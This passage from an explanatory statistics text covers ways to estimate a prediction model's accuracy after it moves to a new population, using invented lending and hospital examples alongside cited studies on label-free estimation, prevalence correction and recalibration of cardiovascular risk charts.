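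Measurement differences can also bias all of these estimators, because any difference in the recorded inputs is taken as a difference in the people. Suppose the source counted applicants as older from age 60, with an error of 5% for the younger group and 20% for the older group, while the new lender counts them as older from 50. The new lender records 60% of its applicants as older, but half of those are in their fifties and would have been in the source's younger group. The true expected error is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, but the calculation gives 14%. Checking definitions before weighting prevents this kind of mistake, although it will not catch random differences in how carefully staff record data.

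### When the same kind of person has a different risk

Suppose the records match and there are plenty of older source applicants, but the score is wrong about 30% of older people in the new market, not 20%. The true error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. All three estimators still give 14%, and a larger sample will not help, because the lender would see the same 400 younger and 600 older applicants whether the error rate among older people was 20% or 30%.

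An unrecorded cause could easily make error rates differ between people of the same age in the two markets. Suppose the score is wrong about 10% of older people who live on a pension and 30% of those who still work. If the source has equal numbers of each, the error for its older group is 20%. If all the older applicants in the new market still work, their error is 30%. Had both lenders recorded employment, the validator could have weighted the source's outcomes by it and got 30%, so it helps to include variables that the model itself does not use.

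However, the validator can include only variables that both places record. In the census, taxi and traffic data described earlier, relationship shift accounted for most of the loss in 87% of the bad moves, and the estimators in this section would have missed that part.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary model, target accuracy can be calculated from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if the assumptions fully determine the target's P(Y given X). As in the lender's example, two situations can produce the same data but have different target accuracies. Any method would return the same estimate for both, so it would be wrong in at least one. Every method therefore depends on an assumption about what kind of shift has happened, and a method that works under one kind can fail under another.

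Even narrowing the choice to two kinds of shift may not be enough. The invented hospital's model flags 11.4% of patients, down from 17% in the source population. Both of these explanations fit, if the flag is treated as the only input:

| | Case-mix shift | Prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Risk of flagged and unflagged patients | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Patients with the disease | 7.5% | 2% |
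| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 80% |
| Wrong predictions | 8.2% | 10.2% |

The doctors' belief that about 2% of patients have the disease favours prevalence shift, but that belief comes from outside the scores. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) provides code for three possible assumptions: that predictive values stay the same, that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, or that the marker and the outcome's other causes all become rarer or more common, with the odds of each changing by the same factor. At a disease rate of 2%, the third assumption gives the hospital a positive predictive value of 24%. It also implies that the model would flag only 6.7% of patients, so the observed rate of 11.4% is evidence against it.

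A learning method may need a lot of unlabelled data even when the source and target populations look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner for populations in which every kind of person is at least half as common in the source as in the target. They proved that no method can guarantee a low target error for every such problem unless the total number of source and target records exceeds a limit that grows with the square root of the number of possible input combinations. For 30 yes-or-no inputs, an error of at most 10% and a 10% chance of failure, the limit is about 25,000 records. For 40 inputs, it is about 810,000.

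The square root appears because, with fewer records, probably no target person exactly matches any source person. In the problem Ben-David and Urner constructed, a single labelled target record would have been enough to find the best rule. Their problem is a worst case. Real risks usually change gradually between similar people, so h or the weights can fill the gaps between records.

### How large a change would overturn the decision

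The lender only needs to know whether the error among its older applicants could be high enough to change its decision. If it will accept an overall error of up to 18%, the older group's error can rise from 20% to 26.7%, since 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 26.7% = 18%. Its loan officers then need to judge whether the error could plausibly be a third higher for older local applicants than for older applicants in the source population.

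Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, turn this into a general method. For a yes-or-no outcome, they let the odds of the outcome differ between the places by a factor e^η for people with the same inputs. If g(x) is the risk in the source, the risk in the target becomes:

e^η g(x) / (e^η g(x) + 1 − g(x))

When η = 0, the same-risk condition holds. A positive η means people in the target have a higher risk than similar people in the source. The validator recalculates performance for a range of η values and looks for the value where the decision changes.

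For the two-group score, suppose the lender funds only the safer group and loses money if more than 8% of the people it funds default. The source risk in that group is 5%, so the lender avoids a loss if η is 0. Multiplying the odds of default by 1.65 (η = 0.5) raises the group's risk to 8%, the lender's limit. The riskier group's default risk then rises from 30% to 41%, and because one applicant in ten belongs to it, the overall default rate among applicants goes from 7.5% to 11.3%.

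The lender can compare that overall rate with what local banks report, which is much easier than judging η directly. If nearby banks see rates around 8%, the plan has some room for error. If they see 12%, the lender should not fund the safer group on the same terms. Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend choosing the range of η this way, from plausible local outcome rates. However, the banks' reported rates probably understate default among applicants in general, because they cover only the customers the banks accepted.

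The researchers tried the method on heart surgery patients, using 430 who had declined to join a trial as the source and 337 who had joined it as the target. About 18.6% of the source patients died within ten years. When the researchers allowed the target's death rate to be anything from half to double that rate, the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Predicting an 18.6% risk for every patient would have scored about 0.09 at the lowest death rate and 0.27 at the highest, so the model seems to have had little or no advantage at either. The researchers did not compare the estimates with the deaths that occurred in the trial, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

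A validator who knows the local outcome rate fairly well can solve for the η that reproduces it and estimate performance at that value. The 2024 paper shows that with several source studies, each has its own η, and the resulting estimates should again agree.

A single η changes everyone's odds by the same factor, but in the lender's example only the older group was different. A local default rate can also look normal when one group does worse than expected and another does better. The lender should also vary η separately for each large group, starting with older applicants, who make up 60% of its market but only 20% of the source.

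## Estimating accuracy from the model's own scores

The calculations in the previous section need source records with known outcomes, which a vendor may refuse to share. Other methods rely mainly on the scores the model gives local people. If a model is calibrated, its scores imply how often it is right. Of 100 patients with a score of 0.9, about 90 have the disease, so flagging all 100 is correct for about 90 of them. Repeating this calculation for every local patient gives an estimate of local performance before any local outcomes are known.

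### From scores to a table of right and wrong predictions

The most direct version is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). Białek, Kuberski and Perrakis (2024), in *We Don't Need No Labels*, describe the method and an extension of it. All three work for NannyML, a venture-backed company that develops software for monitoring models and released CBPE in 2022, so they have a commercial interest in its success. The procedure has four steps:

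1. Calibrate the scores on labelled source records.
2. Average the scores of the flagged people. This estimates positive predictive value.
3. For everyone else, average 1 minus the score. This estimates negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who do not have the outcome.
4. Multiply each average by the number of people in its group. This fills in the table of right and wrong predictions, from which sensitivity, specificity and accuracy follow.

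Suppose the invented hospital's model outputs only two values, 0.47 for a flagged patient and 0.024 for an unflagged one. These are the disease rates of the two groups in the source population, so the model is perfectly calibrated there. The new hospital has 1,140 flagged patients out of 10,000:

| | Estimated from the scores | True, under prevalence shift to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, disease | 536 | 160 |
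| Flagged, no disease | 604 | 980 |
| Not flagged, disease | 213 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no disease | 8,647 | 8,820 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 89.8% |

The method is circular because it uses the model's scores to check those same scores. Its estimate of 47% contains no information about the new hospital. Every flagged patient has a score of 0.47, so the average is 0.47 in any hospital, even one where nobody has the disease or where a faulty scanner makes the flags random.

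If a model has a finer range of scores, its average score can change, but only if the scores change. In the earlier LendingClub example, the default rate rose by about half without a matching rise in predicted risk, so an estimate based on the scores would have missed the change.

In the table, estimated accuracy is off by only two points, but estimated positive predictive value is off by 33. Most patients are healthy and unflagged, and the two columns are nearly the same for them. An estimate of accuracy can therefore look good when the figure doctors need is badly wrong.

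Białek and colleagues cite a proof that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the calibration error in the target population. This bound is useful only if the local calibration error is small, and measuring that error requires local outcomes. Calibration also seems to be among the first things to fail when a model moves to a new population. In the Nigerian test of the maternal-risk model, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 23 points, so an estimate of accuracy could have been wrong by up to 23 points under the bound.

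Their extension, M-CBPE, deals with part of the problem by weighting the source records to resemble the target population, as in the previous section, and calibrating the scores on the weighted records. The calibrated scores should then match local outcome rates if the same-risk and overlap conditions from that section hold.

### Estimating the AUC without outcomes

Medical statisticians have their own version of this idea, the model-based concordance statistic. Suppose two patients have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3. The chance that only the first has the outcome is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that only the second has it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If exactly one of them has it, the model has ranked them correctly with probability 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90. Doing this for all pairs gives the AUC that the model would have if its predictions were true:

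expected AUC = sum over pairs of p(i) × (1 − p(j)) × c(i,j) / sum over pairs of p(i) × (1 − p(j))

Here p(i) is the predicted risk of person i, and c(i,j) is 1 if p(i) is higher than p(j), 0.5 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The sums count each pair in both orders.

For the lender's two-group score, with default risks of 5% and 30%, the formula gives an AUC of 0.66 in the market where one applicant in ten belongs to the riskier group. This matches the true AUC if those risks hold in that market. If both groups defaulted equally often there, the true AUC would be 0.5, but the formula would still give 0.66.

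van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, show the size of the gap in real patients. They built a model of death after brain injury on 1,716 patients in 19 European centres, where its expected AUC was 0.85. For 3,135 patients in 36 centres outside Europe, the formula gave 0.83. Once the researchers had corrected the predictions using the actual deaths, it gave 0.78. The scores alone therefore revealed 0.02 of a fall of 0.07. The rest came from the inputs predicting death less strongly outside Europe, which nobody could have known without outcomes.

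The two effects can also work in opposite directions. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* includes a case where patients varied more than in the source population, which makes ranking easier, but the inputs predicted less strongly, which makes it harder. Comparing only the AUCs led to the wrong conclusion that the two populations were alike. The model-based statistic would have shown an improvement, because it reflects only the greater variety of patients.

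### Correcting for overconfident scores

Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so averaging their raw scores makes them look too accurate. Two common methods use the source data to correct for this. Both start from the model's confidence in its prediction, which is the score for a flagged person and 1 minus the score for anyone else.

Difference of confidences assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere. The validator takes the source accuracy and subtracts any fall in average confidence. Suppose a model was right for 90% of source patients, with an average confidence of 95%. If its average confidence at the new hospital is 92%, the estimated accuracy there is 87%.

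Average threshold confidence uses a cut-off instead. If the model was right for 900 of 1,000 source patients, the validator finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of them exceed, say 0.70. If 820 of 1,000 local patients exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method assumes only that the number of patients above the cut-off matches the number of correct predictions, not that they are the same patients. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced the method and proved that no such method can work without an assumption about the shift.

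A vendor can supply the inputs for these methods without releasing patient records. The first method uses the source accuracy and average confidence, and the second uses only the cut-off.

Both methods usually estimate only accuracy. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) applies them separately to flagged and unflagged patients. This gives the positive and negative predictive values, and the rest of the table follows as in CBPE.

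### How large the errors are at another hospital

Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. On each collection, they trained one model to detect fluid around the lungs, one to detect an enlarged heart and one to detect a collapsed lung. They then estimated every model's performance on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two, and checked the estimates against the true labels. Averaged over the methods, the error in estimated accuracy was about 0.7 percentage points on a model's own collection and 5 points on the others.

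Other measures had much larger errors. The table gives average errors in percentage points (hundredths for the AUC), using the versions that treat flagged and unflagged patients separately:

| Measure | Threshold method, familiar data | Threshold method, other collections | Difference method, other collections | CBPE, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Specificity | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
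| AUC | 0.5 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Sensitivity | 4.0 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 12.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 47.6 |

The CBPE column probably understates how well the method works, because the study used raw scores without the calibration step. Neither of the two standard corrections tested in a side experiment consistently improved the estimates. The study also did not compare the methods with simply assuming that performance stays the same, so it is hard to tell how much the scores added.

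*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that improves accuracy estimates by correcting a model's confidence separately for each diagnosis and averaging several corrected versions. Li and colleagues tested it on a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types, using seven collections from other institutions. MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for average threshold confidence and 20.8 for uncorrected scores. Its estimates of positive predictive value were still off by about 24 points on average across this task and two others that used everyday photographs.

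The researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure. A hospital would have to choose one without being able to see which worked best.

MOVAL's results on medical scans also show that artificial tests can be misleading. One model outlined stroke damage on brain scans, and MOVAL estimated how well its outlines overlapped with the true ones. The estimates were off by an average of 2.1 points when the researchers distorted the scans artificially, but by 25.5 points on real scans from 12 other scanners. On real scans from other hospitals, the average error was only 1.6 points for outlines of the prostate and 2.6 for the heart, so a good result in one application does not predict the result in another.

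Li and colleagues say that their tool can help users decide whether to use a model but can't guarantee that the model is safe. They designed it for changes in scanners and imaging procedures, and advise checking a small labelled sample if the shift is more severe. They also suggest treating wide disagreement between the confidence measures as a warning sign.

### Why prevalence shift defeats these methods

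Flühmann and colleagues also varied the share of test images showing fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. In the model's original test set, the share was 38%. Difference of confidences and average threshold confidence were most accurate at 38%, and their estimates generally got worse as the share moved away from 38%.

The methods failed in different ways. If the validator applies the threshold method directly to sensitivity, by choosing the cut-off that matches the source sensitivity, the estimate stays roughly constant, which is correct under a pure prevalence shift. The same method applied to positive predictive value gives an estimate that changes too little. The versions that estimate the whole confusion matrix followed the change in positive predictive value better, though still with large errors, and wrongly estimated that sensitivity changed too. CBPE was accurate only while the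 model's calibration error was small.

As the previous section showed, the hospital's flagged share of 11.4% fits either a change in case-mix or a rarer disease, and these methods can't be used to distinguish the two. A validator who believes the disease is rarer should correct the scores for the local rate before using any of these estimates.

### Whether the estimates catch a fall in performance

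A rough estimate could still be useful for detecting a drop in performance. To test this, Flühmann and colleagues added two white bars to some X-rays, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, and trained a model on them. The model learned to rely on the bars. They then gave it sets of 1,000 images in which the bars matched the disease less and less often. The estimates fell as the true performance fell, but they remained too high.

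Białek and colleagues ran a larger test on US census records, using 603 combinations of a model, a state and a prediction task, such as whether a person is employed. They trained the models on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 1.4 points, compared with about 0.8 for M-CBPE. For the AUC, the error was about a third smaller with M-CBPE than when assuming no change, and 40% larger with average threshold confidence.

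The alarms were much less reliable than these averages suggest. A change counted as large if it exceeded three standard errors, well beyond ordinary chance variation. M-CBPE missed 32% of the large changes in accuracy and 44% of those in AUC, and about four in ten of its alarms were false.

This problem was also easier than the lender's or the hospital's, because each model stayed in its own state and the estimators had labelled local data from the previous year. Leest and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where a change comes from, so results for a new place could well be worse.

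### Guessing the unknown labels

Pseudo-label discrepancy, or SUDO, uses the patients' data as well as the scores. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *SUDO*, designed it for clinical models whose scores may be overconfident. It needs labelled source records and works as follows:

1. Sort the new patients into bands by score, for example ten.
2. Take a sample from one band, pretend that all of them are healthy, and train a small classifier to tell them from source patients known to be sick.
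3. Pretend that the same patients are all sick, and train another classifier to tell them from source patients known to be healthy.
4. Test both classifiers on other source patients with known outcomes, and subtract one AUC from the other.

If most patients in the band are healthy, the first classifier has learned how sick and healthy people differ and does well on the test. The second does badly because it was trained to separate healthy people from other healthy people. A large difference between the two AUCs therefore means that the band contains mostly one kind of patient, while a difference near zero means that the band is mixed and the model's predictions for it are unreliable.

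The method assumes that what separates sick from healthy patients in the source population also separates them locally. Kiyasseh and colleagues found in simulations that it could fail if this relationship changed drastically. The patients with guessed labels all come from the new site and those with known labels from the old one, so if the new site uses a different scanner, both classifiers could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

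SUDO was tested on 656 images of skin lesions from Stanford, using two models whose AUCs had fallen, one from 0.88 to 0.56 and the other from 0.92 to 0.67. Across the ten score bands, the correlation between the discrepancy and the true share of malignant lesions was −0.84 for one model and −0.76 for the other, where −1 would be a perfect match. On 85,054 tissue images from a hospital that was not in the model's training data, the correlation was −0.79.

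When a model inferred from notes how well cancer patients could manage daily life, the correlation reached an absolute value of 0.95. The test used labelled notes with no distribution shift, so it shows that the method can work, but not that it would work at another hospital.

These correlations show that SUDO can rank groups of patients by how likely they are to be sick, but they don't give the model's sensitivity or positive predictive value. In the bands where the two kinds of patients were most mixed, even the sign of the discrepancy was unstable. One band of cancer notes had a discrepancy of 0.05 with 50 sampled notes and −0.05 with 200. Kiyasseh and colleagues argue that only the size of the discrepancy matters, because a value near zero marks an unreliable band whatever its sign.

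Another way to fill in missing labels is to match new records with source records and use the source outcomes. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) does this and then calculates which inputs account for the estimated change in performance. This could help a validator find a faulty input, but according to the paper, performance can be estimated without labels only with additional constraints on the shift.

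### Choosing between models

A hospital choosing among several models only needs to rank them. Kiyasseh and colleagues turn the discrepancies into one number per model. They start with the patients who have the most extreme scores, average the size of the discrepancies, and repeat this as they include patients with scores closer to the middle. A model gets a high number if it can separate many patients into nearly pure groups. On the skin images, the numbers were 0.864 for the model with an AUC of 0.67 and 0.621 for the one with an AUC of 0.56. This ranking was correct, but with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

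Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, tried this with six models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used three source collections and one target collection that none of the models had seen. Each model had a small classifier trained on the source labels. The table shows the rank correlation with the true order in the target, where 1 is a perfect match:

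| Source collection | Labelled source images held back | Ranking by SUDO | Ranking by source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 7,506 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH | 954 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | 113 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that two adjacent models in the ranking are swapped. Ranking the models by source AUC was as good or better in two of the three cases. Without the extra classifiers, SUDO's correlations ranged from 0.714 to 0.943, and ranking by source AUC was better in two of the three cases.

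SUDO was more useful when source labels were scarce. With only 50 held-back images from CheXpert, its average correlation was 0.880, against 0.706 for the source AUC. For MIMIC the figures were 0.683 and 0.605, so neither gave a dependable ranking.

Larrea and colleagues also adjusted the target images so that pneumonia was as common there as in the source. The adjustment required the target labels, which a hospital would not have, and it removed the prevalence shift that made the other estimators fail. They say the method doesn't need the adjustment, but their results do not show how well the method ranks models without it. They tested only one disease and one target collection.

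### Using a second model as a reference

Checking one model's predictions against another's avoids some of the circularity. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a general model trained on large and varied collections of images and captions. Its method, FRAP, first adjusts the general model's confidence to a scale similar to the tested model's. It then blends the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident, and uses the blend in place of true labels.

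The method counts a prediction as an error if it differs too much from the blend, using a limit set on labelled source data. In 18 tests on photographs, handwritten digits and satellite images, its accuracy estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. With a different general model as the reference, the average error rose to 7.32. The gain was therefore small and depended on the reference, and none of the tests used medical images.

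Agreement is also hard to interpret because the two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose both are right for 90% of patients and each patient is either sick or healthy. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree about 82% of the time. If they are wrong about the same patients, they agree every time, although each is wrong for 10%. Two models trained on the same hospital's data could easily share mistakes.

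In reverse testing, the validator trains a second model on the new records, using the first model's predictions as labels, and then tests it on source records with known outcomes. This method consistently underestimated performance in the census experiments. Even after Białek and colleagues corrected the bias, its error in estimating accuracy was 41% larger than the error from assuming that accuracy had not changed.

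### Which uses the evidence supports

Ranking candidate models is the best-supported use of these methods, though only a few tests support it. A hospital choosing among several models should start with their source AUCs if those were measured on thousands of patients. If the vendors tested their models on only a hundred or so, SUDO may improve the ranking, provided the vendors share some labelled source records.

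These methods can also give early warning of a large fall in accuracy, but they will detect only some falls. If the estimated accuracy drops by ten points, the validator has good reason to stop and investigate. An unchanged estimate is weak evidence that the model still works, because a recession or a drop in disease prevalence could leave the scores unchanged or move them in a misleading direction.

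The evidence does not support using an estimate to certify a level of performance. Suppose the hospital will use its model only if at least 20% of flagged patients have the disease. The smallest average error in estimating positive predictive value on other hospitals' X-rays was about 15 points, so an estimate of 30% would not establish that the model meets this requirement. The hospital's own estimate of 47% is well above the threshold, but the true figure is 14%. The hospital could remove most of that error by correcting the scores for the local disease rate, but it would need a separate source for that rate.

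## Adjusting predictions to the local rate of disease or default

A hospital that cannot link diagnoses to its own patients may still know roughly how common the disease is from a health ministry survey or a register of deaths. A lender with no completed loans can look up default rates published by a credit bureau or central bank. A validator can use these overall rates to correct a model's average prediction, which is often too high or too low when the model is used in a new place. The rates don't show which people had the outcome, so they can't be used to check how well the model ranks people.

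The local rate has to describe the outcome the model predicts, in the kind of people the model will be used on. A survey of all adults in a district will usually find a lower rate of disease than a hospital does, because people go to hospital when they feel ill. Similarly, default rates from local banks leave out the applicants those banks rejected.

### How the local rate changes what a flag means

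The invented hospital's model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a flag is eight times as likely in a sick patient. Doctors call this figure the likelihood ratio. Under prevalence shift it is the same in both places, and the odds of disease (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) follow a simple rule:

odds after a flag = 8 × odds before the flag

In the source population, 10% of patients had the disease, which is odds of 1/9. A flag multiplies the odds by 8, raising them to 8/9, a probability of 47%. Where 2% of patients have the disease, the same flag raises the odds from 1/49 to 8/49, a probability of 14%.

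| Share of patients with the disease | Flagged patients who have it | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 12.4 |
| 2% | 14% | 6.1 |
| 3% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 47% | 1.1 |

If the hospital requires at least 20% of flagged patients to have the disease, the model is acceptable only if the local rate is about 3% or more. The doctors estimate the rate at 2%, so an error of one percentage point could change the decision.

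### Correcting each prediction

The same reasoning gives a correction for individual predictions:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (local prevalence odds / source prevalence odds)

For the hospital, the factor is (1/49) / (1/9) = 0.18. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 0.18 gives odds of 0.079, a risk of about 7%.

The correction changes which patients are above a fixed threshold, but not how patients are ranked. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of 10% or more, they should now treat only patients whose uncorrected prediction is at least 38%.

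Another way is to make the predictions add up to the known total. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one constant to the log-odds of every prediction, chosen so that the average prediction equals the observed rate. It takes that rate from a small labelled group, but the calculation needs only the group's total, so a published figure would also work. For the hospital, a constant of −1.69 lowers the average prediction from 7.5% to 2%. That constant is the logarithm of 0.18, so the two methods agree.

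Matching the average prediction to the local rate and multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of new to old prevalence odds give different results if the case mix has changed. In the lender's new market, fewer applicants belong to the riskier of the score's two groups, so 7.5% default instead of 17.5%, but the risks within the groups are still 5% and 30%. The predictions already average 7.5%, so the first method correctly leaves them unchanged. The second would cut the risks to 2% and 14%, and the lender would expect fewer than half the defaults it will get. A validator should therefore compare the average prediction with the local rate before correcting anything.

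### Estimating the rate from the model's flags

If no survey exists, a validator can try to estimate the local rate from the model's output. The share of patients flagged is a poor estimate, as Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out for medical tests. The hospital flags 11.4% of its patients, but most of them are healthy. The adjustment now known as the Rogan–Gladen formula removes the expected errors:

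rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital, this is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70 = 2%.

The result depends heavily on specificity when the disease is rare. Suppose the true rate is 2% and local specificity is 0.88, but the formula still uses 0.90. The model flags 13.4% of patients, and the formula estimates the disease rate at 4.8%. The hospital would then expect 29% of flagged patients to have the disease and would accept the model, but the true share is 12%.

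If local specificity were 0.92 instead, the model would flag 9.4% and the formula would give an estimate of −0.8%. An online calculator from Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, marks such results as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. An impossible estimate is a useful warning, but a wrong estimate can also look plausible, as 4.8% does.

Chance also adds error to the hospital's estimate of 2%, with a margin of about 0.9 percentage points either way for 10,000 patients and 2.8 points for 1,000. Ausvet's calculator treats sensitivity and specificity as exactly known when it works out this margin. The developers measured specificity on 9,000 healthy people, and allowing for the uncertainty in that measurement widens the margin for 10,000 patients from 0.9 to about 1.2 points.

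Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed a version for models that choose among any number of outcomes, such as several diagnoses. They call it black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the model's predictions, and they note that epidemiologists had a similar method by 1966. It has four steps:

1. Use labelled source records to find the share of people with each combination of prediction and true outcome.
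2. Run the model on the new people and record the share who receive each prediction.
3. Find the multiplier for each true outcome that makes the source table reproduce the new shares.
4. Multiply each outcome's source rate by its multiplier.

The hospital has two equations, one for flagged patients and one for the rest:

0.08 × w(sick) + 0.09 × w(healthy) = 0.114

0.02 × w(sick) + 0.81 × w(healthy) = 0.886

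The solution is w(sick) = 0.2 and w(healthy) = 1.09, so the estimated rate is 0.2 × 10% = 2%, as before. Dividing 0.2 by 1.09 gives 0.18, the factor for correcting individual predictions.

The method assumes prevalence shift, and every outcome found locally must also occur in the source data. The model may be inaccurate or badly calibrated as long as its predictions differ between the outcomes, but a weak model makes the estimate less precise. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.60, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by 0.20 instead of 0.70, so any error in the flagged share has 3.5 times the effect. For rare outcomes the multiplier can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero.

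Their experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs in which they changed the mix of classes themselves, so the prevalence-shift assumption held by design. They also suggest a way to test the assumption. The hospital would count each sick source patient as 0.2 of a patient and each healthy one as 1.09, then compare the weighted source records with its own. If the ages or blood results still differ by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence has changed.

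A hospital without the source table can use the model's scores instead, if the model was calibrated in the source population. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) leaves black-box shift estimation out of its main comparison because that method needs labelled data for the table. The paper tests expectation-maximization (EM), which corrects the scores for a guessed rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats. Starting from 10%, the hospital's guesses would be 7.5%, 6.1%, 5.1% and so on, settling at 2%.

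None of these methods can distinguish a change in the disease rate from a change in equipment. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested models that identify dividing cells on tissue images from scanners not used in their training. On some scanners, the models' share of positive results shifted, and the estimated share of dividing cells shifted in the same direction by a larger amount.

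The researchers also tried moving the threshold to keep the share of positive predictions the same as in the source data. For one model, this raised the F1 score from 0.725 to 0.760 on the new scanner. When they changed the mix so that only 20% of the cells were dividing, the same adjustment lowered the score from 0.609 to 0.566. A hospital with a new scanner and an unknown disease rate would not know whether the adjustment would help or hurt.

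### Heart-risk charts for whole regions

Cardiovascular medicine has used totals on a large scale. Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019), in *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, built models of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 376,177 people, about 90% of them in Europe and North America. They then adapted the models to 21 world regions without following individuals in each one. In outline, this kind of recalibration works as follows:

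1. Estimate from the original studies how much smoking, blood pressure and other factors raise the risk.
2. For each region, sex and age group, find the average levels of these factors and calculate the model's risk for a person with those averages.
3. Find the published rate of heart attacks and strokes for the same group.
4. Compare the two across age groups, and use the relationship to rescale every individual's prediction.

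The adjustment is large. Two 60-year-old male smokers with the same blood pressure and cholesterol have predicted risks of 11% if one lives in Andean Latin America and 30% if the other lives in central Asia.

Kaptoge and colleagues tested how well the predictions ranked people by risk in 19 other studies with over a million people. The C index, a version of the AUC for events over time, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. They had much less evidence on calibration. One check compared the predictions with the incidence estimates already used for the adjustment, so it could show only that the rescaling had worked. The only nationally representative study available was from New Zealand, where predicted and observed five-year risks agreed well. Many poorer countries have no direct counts of new cases, so their published rates are estimates.

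Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China*, tested the East Asian version of the WHO model on 412,225 people. It underestimated risk in eight of the ten regions. A single rate for East Asia could not fit every region, since the ten-year risk of stroke was over 30% in one and under 10% in another. Recalibrating the model for each region raised the C index across all women from 0.674 to 0.749, because the predictions then reflected the differences between regions. Within each region, the C index changed by at most 0.007.

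An earlier study had found that the same model overestimated risk in China. Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to their broader definition of events, which included angina and more kinds of stroke-related disease. A hospital that takes its event total from a register with a broader definition than the model's would raise its predictions unnecessarily.

The European equivalent, *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), starts from death rates because countries record deaths more reliably than non-fatal heart attacks. It sorts countries into four risk regions and multiplies deaths by the number of events per death, estimated from registers and studies covering 10.8 million people. The researchers had no suitable data on events per death for the highest-risk region, so they used figures from the next-highest. They also assume that each risk factor raises risk by the same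 proportion everywhere.

Later checks have mostly found SCORE2's predictions too high. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, found that SCORE2 systematically overestimated risk, especially for older people, in UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers. Volunteers tend to be healthier than average, so the predictions may be more accurate for the whole population. In a French study of 4,626 older people, *SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)* reports a predicted risk of 14.0% and an observed risk of 10.6%. The French participants took cholesterol-lowering drugs more often than the people in the original study, which may explain some of the gap.

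Predicted risk also depends on the choice of model. *Regional variations in cardiovascular risk predictions* applied three models to the same 86,430 people in 53 national surveys. The average predicted risk was 3.7% with SCORE2, 7.8% with the WHO model and 12.4% with the older Framingham model. The models do not all count the same events, so their averages need not match, but a clinic would treat very different numbers of people depending on which model it adopted.

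### Scaling credit scores to a long-run default rate

Banks do something similar when they scale a score to a long-run default rate, which they call the central tendency. They multiply every predicted risk by the same factor:

factor = long-run default rate / average predicted default rate

Suppose the invented lender's predictions average 7.5% and the central bank reports a long-run rate of 10% for similar applicants. Multiplying every prediction by 1.33 corrects the average and raises the two groups' risks from 5% to 6.7% and from 30% to 40%. Adding the same constant to every applicant's log-odds to reach that average gives 6.9% and 38%. The methods differ more for very risky applicants, and multiplication would turn a risk of 80% into an impossible 107%.

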